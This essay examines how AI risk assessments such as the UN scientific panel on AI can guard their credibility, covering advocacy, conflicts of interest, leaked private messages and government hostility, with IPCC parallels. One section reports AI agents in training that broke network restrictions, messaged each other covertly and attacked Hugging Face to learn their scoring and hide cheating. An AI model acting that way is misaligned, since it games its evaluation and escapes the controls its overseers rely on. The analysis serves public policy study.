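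Forecasters should sign their forecasts and disclose their interests. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in AI development in the same post as their 2027 forecast, and employees of AI companies may gain from excitement about rapid progress. Readers should know this, even though it doesn't make a forecast wrong. The register should also include people who expect slow progress, or the choice of forecasters will determine the result.

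The assessment's own findings should cover only the measured trend, its weaknesses and how much forecasters disagree. If authors include a projection in an executive summary, they should state the condition it depends on in the same sentence and give at least two dates. "Between May 2027 and spring 2028, if software time horizons keep doubling every four to seven months" is harder to turn into a headline than "2027". Some journalists will still report this as a UN prediction, but the authors can point to the full sentence.

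The condition about a halt in training matters because a forecast can change what people do. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If companies did slow down and powerful AI did not arrive in 2027, critics would probably call the forecast a false alarm. The scorer should mark such forecasts void. But the register must define a slowdown in advance. Otherwise forecasters could blame any missed date on one.

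## When does an assessment start to look like advocacy?

A forecast that powerful AI will arrive within two years can sound like an argument for slowing down, even if its authors recommend nothing. The IPCC and the UN Panel both follow the rule that assessments should be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. The rule governs the text of their reports, but readers also judge an assessment by who its authors are, which subjects they pick, when they publish and what they tell journalists.

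### What the rule allows

Under this rule, "outside testers find flaws that developers miss" would be a finding, while "governments should require outside testing" would be a recommendation.

At the launch of the Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the UN Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, Yoshua Bengio answered that recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized" and weaken its ability to provide evidence. His co-chair, Maria Ressa, said that the report was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it did not prescribe policy. But minutes earlier, António Guterres had introduced the report by telling governments "do not wait". He is free to call for action, and he left before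 the co-chairs spoke, but anyone watching heard his appeal and the scientists' findings at the same event.

Authors can also come close to recommending a policy by writing about what a goal requires. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that there are concrete steps to close the gaps in governments' ability to assess AI, but that each "requires sustained investment". This is strictly a claim about means and ends, but a finance minister would probably read it as a request for money. The panel could have avoided this by estimating what the investment would cost and achieve, so that a government could decide it wasn't worth it.

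### Do IPCC summaries exaggerate?

An assessment can push readers toward a policy by stressing the worst possibilities. Galiani and colleagues tested whether the IPCC does this in a preprint. According to Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, they matched about 114,000 pairs of claims from the IPCC's six full assessments and from newspaper articles. Three AI models scored each pair from −2 to +2. A positive score meant that the later text put more emphasis on the severe end of the range given in the earlier one.

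In all six assessments, the Summary for Policymakers scored as more severe than the longer Technical Summary. The average shift was between 4 and 13 per cent of the maximum possible, and it was largest in 2007. The maximum score is 2, so a 13 per cent shift is an average score of 0.26, as if about one claim in four had moved up by a point and the rest had not moved. Newspapers added a further 5 to 9 per cent.

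The finding by Galiani's team doesn't refute the older argument that climate scientists err on the side of caution, though Pielke thinks it does. The team compared one IPCC text with another, while the older argument is about whether IPCC projections matched what later happened to the climate. Both can be true, because a summary can stress the top of a range that is itself too low.

The result is also preliminary, as Pielke says, because the researchers have not released their data. The three AI models may agree because they share the same biases, so people should check a sample of the scores. Stressing the high end of a range isn't always a distortion, since an engineer planning a sea wall needs to know how high the water might rise. The UN Panel could run the same test on its own summaries, which may exaggerate benefits as well as risks. Its claim about self-driving laboratories, for example,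 exaggerated a benefit.

### Conflicts of interest and strong opinions

In 2010 critics of Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chairman, complained that he advised companies with a stake in climate policy and campaigned for particular policies. The accountancy firm KPMG found no evidence that he had profited personally from the advisory work. But the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy at the time, so he could not show that he had followed one. Harold Shapiro's InterAcademy Council committee recommended a strict policy and warned that straying into advocacy could only hurt the IPCC's credibility.

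The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, which governments adopted in 2011, defines a conflict as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give anyone an unfair advantage. If a reasonable person could question an author's objectivity, the IPCC treats this as a potential conflict. The policy covers the IPCC's leaders, authors, review editors and support staff.

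The policy treats an author's firm view differently if the author has nothing to gain from it. It considers the view a bias, which the IPCC is supposed to address by choosing a team with a range of views.

In an assessment of AI risk, someone who owns shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest, which she can disclose or remove by selling them. Someone who has argued for years that AI could kill everyone has a strong opinion, and the best safeguard is a colleague who disagrees. A third person may think that job losses deserve more space than engineered pandemics. Disclosure forms won't settle that question, because people can disagree about which risks matter most without being biased.

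Even a false accusation can harm an assessment. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report, however competent its authors.

### Do scientists lose credibility when they campaign?

In an experiment published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 American adults a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. Some posts only reported a finding, while others urged a particular policy. People found the scientist about equally credible whichever post they read, except when he called for more nuclear power stations.

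Floyd Zhang found a larger effect when an institution took sides. In a study published in 2023, he told a random selection of Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Donald Trump's supporters trusted *Nature* much less after hearing this, asked for fewer of its articles about vaccines, and trusted scientists in general less. Biden's supporters hardly changed their views.

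The experiments tested different kinds of advocacy, so they can't show that an institution always loses more trust than an individual. An election is also more divisive than most policy questions. Still, the experiments suggest that a Panel member can sign an appeal without losing much trust, while an appeal from the Panel itself would be riskier. Bengio is a difficult case because he leads both AI assessments, and people may assume that he speaks for them when he speaks for himself.

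### Who has outside interests?

Bengio, who leads both assessments, is also co-president of LawZero, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. He launched this non-profit in 2025 to develop AI that does not pursue goals of its own. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. In September 2025, before their appointment to the UN Panel, he and Ressa backed a call for governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026.

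Their support for red lines is an opinion, which the IPCC's approach would balance by including members who disagree. LawZero is harder to classify. It is a non-profit, so Bengio won't get rich from it, but its case for funding is stronger if today's AI agents are dangerous. That gives him a professional interest, though a public one, in one of the questions he helps the Panel assess.

Several members work for companies. Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. These appear to be the four employees of big American technology companies whom Tony Oweke counted for the Council on Foreign Relations. Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, and Andrei Neznamov is a managing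 director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank.

The Preliminary Report cites a company blog post about GigaChat, a model that Sberbank's group develops. Nothing suggests that Neznamov added the citation, but a reader who notices the connection will wonder. The Panel could have prevented this by stating who drafted the passage.

Governments can also use conflict-of-interest concerns against each other. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

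There are good reasons to include people with such ties. Company researchers know how developers train and test models, and few outsiders do. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* states that membership is unpaid, so most members need another job. Choosing only academics would not solve the problem, because companies fund much of the research at universities. And people often hold strong opinions because they have studied the evidence. If the UN had excluded Bengio for his opinions, it would have favoured experts who were less worried or had kept quiet.

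It is also hard to predict which way a company's interests will push its employees. They might play down a risk to avoid regulation, or stress it because calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful. OpenAI itself called the breach of Hugging Face a "warning shot", according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

### What members must disclose

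The UN General Assembly (2025) requires members of the UN Panel to disclose their conflicts of interest when nominated and to keep those disclosures up to date. An earlier draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The final rule is firmer but omits those words, which gives members more room to decide that an interest doesn't count.

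In July, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden complained that none of this information was public. Their paper, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), noted that the report contained no declarations of members' interests and named the donors but not how much they gave or on what conditions. Other bodies vary in how much they disclose. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee review them.

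Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish each member's declaration of interests and to set up a committee that can exclude members from work where they have a conflict of interest. Both would help. Members may be more frank if their declarations stay private, but then everyone else has to trust the committee, and the Panel does not appear to have one.

The critics also made disclosures. Virginia Dignum, one of the authors, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel. The website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund also supports the Panel. The shared donor evidently did not stop the website from publishing the criticism.

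The Safety Report lists its contributors' affiliations, but these don't reveal shares, consulting fees or research grants, and no fuller list of the contributors' interests appears to be public.

### The first thematic brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on hacking tasks bypassed network restrictions and exchanged messages, although each was supposed to work alone. In July, hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find out how OpenAI scored their work and to hide that they had cheated. Nobody directed the individual steps. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published outside investigations.

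The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, 26 days later. On the brief's web page, the Panel calls it an "advance unedited version" and promises to list earlier versions beside any update. In UN usage, this label usually means that UN editors have not finished editing the language and layout. Readers cannot tell from it whether outside scientists checked the content.

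The members relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. They made no recommendations, gave no probability of a severe loss of control, and presented practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. Their main argument, in passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, is about misalignment, in which a system consistently acts toward a goal that conflicts with what its user wants. A more capable system may avoid mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge, but greater capability can make misalignment worse because the system gets better at achieving the wrong goal.

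The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), went further. The Panel first calls it an open question whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them, then writes in the next sentence, "In simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling." That turns an open question into a trend. One incident can show that safeguards failed at one company, but showing that the whole approach is falling apart takes more, such as evidence that well-run safeguards are also failing. In the passages Common Dreams quotes, the brief lists failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and similar credentials, monitoring and response, and concludes that developers need to combine several layers of protection. Security engineers have recommended layers for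 decades, so this finding supports the traditional model.

News reports then simplified the press release. Common Dreams put "unraveling" in its headline. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that "current firewalls" were unravelling and that the Panel had called for changes. The brief makes no recommendations, but the news agency's mistake is partly understandable, because the press release quotes Panel member Qinghua Lu as saying "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

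The brief's publication date added to the impression of a campaign. World leaders were in New York for the General Assembly, and on the day the brief came out, Guterres issued a statement supporting it and 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. The members were right to publish while governments were paying attention, but the timing meant that more people would see any careless sentence.

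The precautionary principle holds that governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against a serious threat. Neither the press release nor the web page names the principle, but the release states that uncertainty about a severe loss of control is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. That is correct, and it is part of the case for precaution. A full case would also need an argument that governments should accept the drawbacks of acting now to avoid a harm nobody can yet estimate. How much risk to accept is a political choice, which the Panel left to governments.

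Some ideas in the press release are also close to Bengio's own work. It quotes him on three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. It also warns that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, which is the problem he founded LawZero to solve. METR investigated the agents' behaviour separately, so the evidence does not depend on him. But the finding would have been harder to dismiss as Bengio's personal cause if a member with no stake in the answer had presented it.

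### What the critics said about the brief

In October, three of the Umeå researchers published *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). They ask why the Panel chose this incident for its first brief, and why it treated the breach as a new problem of AI agents when it could be a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. The choice was reasonable, because the incident was serious and unusually well documented. The Panel's later brief on capacity-building also shows that its interests are wider than loss of control. This complaint is mostly a disagreement about priorities. In July, the Umeå group had written that they did not doubt members' integrity, but that the Preliminary Report's emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research of some of the Panel's most prominent members. The Panel could respond by publishing the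 subjects it considered and its reasons for choosing among them.

Tucker and colleagues' objection to the framing is more serious. They argue that OpenAI's system "did exactly what it was built to do", because the company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced the rules weakly. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* gives some support for this, reporting that 30 to 40 per cent of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed.

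But the same article makes "exactly" hard to defend. The agents had already found a way to cheat that would have earned full marks, and they attacked Hugging Face because they wrongly expected a further check. A minority of the agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. OpenAI called the agents' actions "unintended", according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The company has an obvious interest in describing them that way, but it can still be to blame for behaviour it did not intend.

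Tucker's team also object to the brief's language. The brief states that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and don't imply a humanlike mind, and that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices". Yet it also states that some agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the good of the group. The critics are right to object to "willingly", because investigators can see what an agent wrote and did, but not whether it was willing. However, the critics go too far when they treat the agents' messages as no more than plausible text. If a message about breaking into a server comes just before the break-in, investigators should take it seriously, whatever is happening inside the model.

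The wording may have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are looking into the incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour may end up making the company's defence for it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and that OpenAI had lost control of much of its own computing infrastructure. These emphases are compatible, since a company can lose control of its agents through its own negligence. An assessment should therefore describe the company's decisions in as much detail as the agents' actions.

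The critics want companies held liable for the harm they cause. The brief discusses liability but notes difficulties, such as proving what caused a loss and deciding what counts as reasonable care. The Panel could not have recommended liability without breaking its own rule, but it could give legal options as much space as technical ones. The critics say it concentrated on technical controls.

They also dislike a passage in which the members write that some experts find extinction plausible, others think it highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists. This complaint is odd because they had asked the Panel in July to show disagreements openly.

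The complaint about opacity is the easiest to address. As the Umeå group pointed out in July, the Preliminary Report doesn't explain how members chose its subjects or settled their disagreements. A page at the end of each brief could list the drafters and anyone who stood aside because of a conflict of interest, and describe any dissent.

In July, Eryk Salvaggio made a related objection in Tech Policy Press to the Preliminary Report's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed" to operate with some autonomy. It dropped both terms in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored only "designed". The UN Panel's definition has neither, and describes systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that this wording hides the people responsible and reflects Bengio's concern with AI that behaves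 in ways its designers don't expect.

The wording did change, but the change began years before the Panel existed, so Bengio's influence is at most part of the explanation. Salvaggio himself quotes the report's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. Bengio had also told reporters at the July launch that AI is "developed by humans under societal rules and incentives". The Panel would lose nothing by adding the words "that people design" to the definition.

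### The co-chairs' own warning

On the day the brief came out, the co-chairs spoke against alarmist language. A reporter had asked about recent claims by former AI company employees that AI could kill everyone. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Ressa replied that people had treated the risk either as "existential" or as something that "doesn't really matter", when the truth was more nuanced. Bengio wanted scientists to distinguish what they know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. He warned that if scientists shout about the risks, other people can shout just as loudly.

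Barral, the Google DeepMind executive, said at the same event that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio, who has warned about AI for years, was making much the same point, which makes Barral's remark harder to dismiss as a company protecting its business.

By that standard, someone should have cut the sentence about unravelling. The review editor who checks an executive summary could also check the press release and remove any claim stronger than the brief. Members who want to tell governments what "we need" to do could still do so in articles under their own names.

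## What happens if the authors' private messages become public?

Nobody edits the messages that authors send each other while they work, so these can contain careless sentences that a review editor could have cut from a press release. The climate scientists whose emails appeared online in 2009 had not expected strangers to read them. People who assess AI should expect strangers to read their messages, because hackers, leakers, journalists and courts have already exposed private messages in the AI field.

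### How messages get out

The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early the previous year and copied details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. An assessment body would probably be an easier target. The UN Panel's 40 members work for dozens of employers, and anyone who guesses one member's password can read everything the others have sent to that member.

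Private messages can become public without a hack, because any recipient can pass them on. In July 2025 WIRED published a note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had sent to his staff about accepting investment from the Gulf states. He wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He was explaining a trade-off to colleagues, but the remark made an awkward headline.

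Freedom-of-information laws let people request records from public bodies. In 2025 *New Scientist* used the British law to obtain the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had asked the chatbot which podcasts he should appear on. The department he led runs the AI Security Institute, where most of the Safety Report's secretariat works.

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and can use a subpoena to require people outside the case to hand them over. These documents can include chatbot records. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, a judge in a copyright case rejected OpenAI's argument that disclosing conversations would harm its users' privacy, on the grounds that the company would remove identifying details and a court order would protect the material.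 An author who drafts a chapter with a chatbot may therefore create another set of records that a court could demand.

Legislators and regulators can also ask for documents. In September 2026 Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Neither inquiry is known to have sought an assessor's messages, but both could obtain what an assessor wrote to a company. The commission must generally keep such documents confidential, but a Senate committee can publish them.

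### The founders of OpenAI in court

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed its charitable mission. OpenAI replied that he was trying to hold back a competitor of his own AI company.

The case made public years of private arguments about strategy. Capacity Media's *OpenAI, Tesla mulled buying Cerebras* quotes a 2017 email in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reminded Musk that they had wanted to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Sutskever warned against any structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself. A year later, Musk told the other founders that the project "needs billions per year immediately or forget it", according to the Associated Press' *Could anything but profit steer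 AI?*.

At the three-week trial in 2026, the lawyers showed emails, diary entries and text messages. Altman's texts with a former OpenAI executive inspired memes and parody songs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The two sides also argued over a trophy of a golden donkey's backside, and the judge let the jury see a photograph of it. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup* explains that Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, had helped award the trophy to an intern whom Musk had called a "jackass" for challenging him about AI safety.

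Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that an advisory jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge agreed and dismissed his claims. The court therefore never ruled on whether the messages proved what he said they did, but they remain public. Some of what came out was gossip, but two former board members also testified about their doubts over Altman's truthfulness, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust OpenAI's account of its own models.

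An assessor could be drawn into a case like this without being a party to it. Anything she emails to a company, such as a reply to its comments on a draft, stays in the company's archive, and the company's opponents in an unrelated lawsuit may obtain it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from outside groups. It subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws and had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reports that OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode that August and another on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally.

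According to a news report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*, the company asked for, among other things, documents about any part Musk had played in founding Encode, and communications between Musk, Encode and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whom Musk had reportedly tried to involve in a bid for OpenAI. Calvin and others said OpenAI also sought private messages about SB 53, a California bill on advanced AI safety that Encode supported, according to The Decoder. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, said the company had demanded all his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other campaigners.

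Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine fact-finding in the Musk case. OpenAI suspected that competitors were backing its critics. He said that sheriffs often deliver such papers and that OpenAI had submitted comments on SB 53 but had not opposed it. The nonprofits called the demands far too broad and accused the company of intimidation. Calvin said the documents about Musk and Zuckerberg did not exist. Johnston said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied, "man I wish". It is unclear whether any of the groups handed over other messages.

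OpenAI had a fair reason to ask who was funding a group that supported Musk in court. Its demand for The Midas Project's messages to journalists and lawmakers is much harder to justify on those grounds. Whatever the company intended, a broad subpoena is expensive for a small nonprofit watchdog to answer, and the watchdog's contacts may stop writing to it frankly. A similar demand could also cover a group's comments on a confidential draft of an AI assessment.

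### Emails from the critics of climate science

The closest recent parallel to the emails of 2009 involves five researchers who dispute mainstream climate science. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, chose them in 2025 to write a report on the effects of greenhouse gases. John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer worked in secret as the Climate Working Group. The Energy Department published their report that July, on the day the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its "endangerment finding", the legal basis for US limits on greenhouse gases.

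Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued under a 1972 law that requires committees advising the federal government to hold public meetings and keep open records. The five had met in secret at least 18 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The department argued that the law did not apply because the five had only exchanged facts and information with an official, but Judge William Young ruled against it on 30 January 2026.

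A week earlier he had ordered the release of 19 disputed emails in full. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* explains that he thought the public's interest in knowing how the group had worked and who had reviewed its draft outweighed the privacy of the people named. By March the two campaign groups had posted more than 100,000 pages online, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Records of Trump Administration's Illegal "Climate Working Group" Available Online* (2026).

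The public had good reason to want some of the information in the emails. In one, quoted by the Environmental Defense Fund, an official told the authors that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding, and that the EPA wanted the Energy Department's name on the document. The department had announced that its scientists had reviewed the report rigorously. But Waldman (2026), in *DOE sees bigger role for climate contrarians, records show*, found that one reviewer had written, days before publication, that the topics would take more time to review properly. Another admitted to lacking the technical depth of scientists at the department's laboratories.

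Volcovici reports in *U.S. federal court says Energy Department climate group violated law* that the department's spokesman replied that the campaigners had tried to silence scientists. The five authors may not have broken the 1972 law themselves. The Environmental Defense Fund says the ruling covers the working group, but the Clearinghouse reports that the judge found persuasive evidence against only the department and Wright. The EPA later said its final repeal did not rely on the group's report.

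### Candour and misconduct

Private messages read badly in public partly because colleagues leave out what they both know. Suppose a UN Panel member writes, "We have to kill the bioweapons number before Geneva." This is careful editing if the number came from a withdrawn preprint, but it could be a cover-up if a company had complained about the number. A stranger can't tell which from the sentence alone, and an opponent has little reason to quote the rest of the exchange.

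Anyone who searches a 100,000-page archive will find a few embarrassing lines, however well the writers behaved, and readers who see only those lines can't judge how typical they are.

RealClimate's *A peek behind the curtain* (2026) shows how easily critics can misread private messages. It quotes an email in which McKitrick imagined a US National Academies review calling the group's report "biased and incomplete", and suggests that he had almost realised what he was doing. But careful authors often try to predict the harshest review they could get. The post also lists the group's remarks about people they disliked, which are not evidence about the quality of their report. RealClimate's contributors had objected when opponents treated climate scientists' emails in much the same way.

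A message reveals misconduct if it shows that someone broke a rule or knowingly told the public something untrue. The reviewers' comments come close to this, because they contradict what the department claimed about the review. Some of the emails about secrecy are harder to judge. Koonin urged his co-authors to keep most messages among themselves, because emails to the department could be released under the Freedom of Information Act. He did not think they had written anything "untoward", but he feared somebody might twist their words, a worry many climate scientists would understand.

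According to a letter from four senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), Koonin also asked whether Spencer had a Gmail address to use, since his public university address might be open to the same requests. Fear of being quoted unfairly could also explain why he asked. But using Gmail would have made messages about a government report harder to get for people who might have had a legal right to see them, which makes his request much worse than a rude remark about a colleague.

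### Who is most exposed?

People who work on the AI assessments have very different legal protection, depending on who employs them and which project a message concerns.

| Whose messages? | Who could demand them? | What might protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel members, on Panel business | Courts and legislatures, if the UN waives its protection | The UN's 1946 immunities convention |
| British officials in the Safety Report's secretariat | Anyone, under the UK's Freedom of Information Act | Exemptions, for example for policy advice and international relations |
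| Authors at public universities | In many places, anyone | Exemptions for research, which vary from place to place |
| Authors and reviewers at AI companies | Courts, legislatures and regulators | Limits that a judge sets, and confidentiality between lawyer and client |

UN Panel members are "experts on mission". Section 22 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations gives such experts "inviolability for all papers and documents", so a government that has joined the convention may not seize official papers from them or make them hand any over. Section 22 also protects them from lawsuits over what they write for the UN. The Secretary-General can waive this immunity, and must do so if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN.

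This protection does not stop a hacker, and it covers a member's work for the Panel but not her other jobs. The drafters had paper documents in mind, so a court might have to decide how the rule applies to a personal email account. A recipient's copy may also lack the protection. If Bengio wrote to a British official about both of his assessments in one email, somebody could request the official's copy under British law.

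The Safety Report has no comparable immunity. British officials can refuse some requests, but under many of the exemptions they must first weigh the public interest in disclosure. The law probably doesn't cover messages sent only between writers outside government, unless someone copies in the secretariat.

Authors at public universities can't be sure how a court will treat their emails. In 2014 Virginia's supreme court let the University of Virginia withhold emails by the climate scientist Michael Mann, because state law exempted certain unpublished research records. Another state's law might have required their release. Politicians can also approach authors directly. Lofgren (2025), the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' science committee, wrote to ask Judith Curry for an interview about the working group. She could not compel Curry to attend, though a committee with subpoena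 power could.

The UN Panel's legal protection also makes it less accountable. No freedom-of-information law applies to it, so if its members gave in to pressure from a donor, outsiders might find out only through a leak. The Panel therefore has more reason than the Safety Report to voluntarily publish an account of its decisions.

### What the authors can do beforehand

Authors should use official accounts for official work. The UN Panel's secretariat could give each member an account and a shared workspace, with strong login checks, to keep Panel messages separate from a member's work for Meta or a university. One hack could then expose more, so the system would need better security than most personal accounts have.

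Moving to Gmail gives authors less secrecy than they may expect. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *EDF Calls on Energy Secretary, National Archives to Ensure Proper Preservation* (2026), US federal rules require employees who use a personal account for government business to copy the message to an official account within 20 days. The public can request the message wherever it is stored. The Fund cites a 2016 appeals court ruling about emails that President Obama's science adviser kept in a private account. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, the think tank that opposes an "IPCC for AI", won that case.

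At least three Energy Department appointees used personal accounts for work on the climate report, according to NOTUS. One of them, Travis Fisher, warned the authors from his personal address that outsiders could easily obtain his departmental emails, and that warning is now public.

A written record of disputes would protect honest authors best. For each contested claim, the authors could write half a page on the sources, the objections, the decision and any dissent, and publish it with the reviewers' comments. If a message about killing a bioweapons number later leaked, anyone could look up why the authors had removed it. However, authors may write a bland record and have the real argument by telephone. Discussing half-formed ideas that way is acceptable, as long as the authors write down the actual reasons for their decision.

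Before anyone has a reason to want its messages, a body should also decide how long to keep them. Keeping everything forever would expose more messages to theft, but deleting them too soon would destroy evidence that a later inquiry needed. The body might delete emails about travel after three months, and keep drafts and messages about evidence for ten years. Someone must be able to suspend all deletion as soon as the body receives a request or expects a lawsuit or an investigation.

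Publishing drafts early would make a leak less newsworthy, and outsiders might catch mistakes. However, journalists would quote provisional numbers as findings, and companies would know which sentences to lobby against. For yearly reports, the AI bodies would do better to publish the review draft alongside the final version, as the IPCC does. Thematic briefs are produced too quickly for a separate public draft.

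None of this will prevent every leak. If messages leak, the body should quickly publish the rest of the exchange, removing only personal details and anything that poses a security risk, and ask an outsider to investigate any sign of misconduct. Someone besides the authors should also explain what the messages meant.

### Deleting messages to avoid disclosure

It is normal to delete old emails on a fixed schedule, but wrong to delete them because somebody might ask to see them, even where no law forbids it. Governments rely on an assessment because they can find out how its authors reached their findings, and an author who destroys that evidence prevents them from finding out. The author may also lose a defence, because a full record can show that a mistake was careless rather than dishonest, as the IPCC's review record did after the glacier error.

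Deletion can also be a crime. In Britain it is an offence to destroy information to prevent its disclosure to someone who has requested it and is entitled to it. In the United States, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. In civil cases, courts can also penalise companies that withhold evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 the New York Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked a federal court to punish OpenAI for allegedly withholding evidence in their copyright lawsuits.

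In 2008, Phil Jones asked Michael Mann to delete emails about the IPCC's report, after a member of the public had requested such correspondence from Jones's university. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office said in 2010 that the university had not handled the requests properly, but that the time limit for prosecution had passed.

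## Can AI assessments survive the hostility of a major government?

An assessment body can often limit the damage from a leak by publishing the whole exchange, but it can do much less about a government that doesn't want it to exist. In early 2026 the United States ordered its agencies out of the IPCC, declined to back the Safety Report and voted against the UN Panel's list of members. All three have carried on, but US hostility threatens the two AI assessments more than the IPCC because most of the leading AI companies are American.

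### Why reform could not keep the United States in the IPCC

The IPCC survived the crisis of 2010. Governments reformed its procedures the following year, and it has since completed two full assessments. On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum telling US agencies to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC (*Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026).

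Trump gave no reason for leaving the IPCC in particular. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quotes a fact sheet in which the White House complained that many of the 66 organizations promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* (Harvey and Schonhardt, 2026) notes that the decision also fits Trump's own views about global warming.

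Better IPCC procedures would almost certainly not have changed the president's mind about leaving. None of the stated reasons concerns how IPCC authors choose sources or correct mistakes, and the same memorandum also orders withdrawal from the International Cotton Advisory Committee. A president who rejects the IPCC's main conclusion won't care how carefully its authors reached it. The scandals of 2009 and 2010 may have made leaving easier by giving Republican politicians a reason to distrust climate scientists, but no later reform could undo that.

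The administration had already shown that a hostile government can withdraw people and funding from an assessment. In February 2025 it kept US officials and scientists from attending an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, and NASA cancelled a contract for staff who supported Working Group III. The IPCC still kept its American authors, because when the government nominated nobody for the next assessment, a group of universities and the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, nominated candidates instead.

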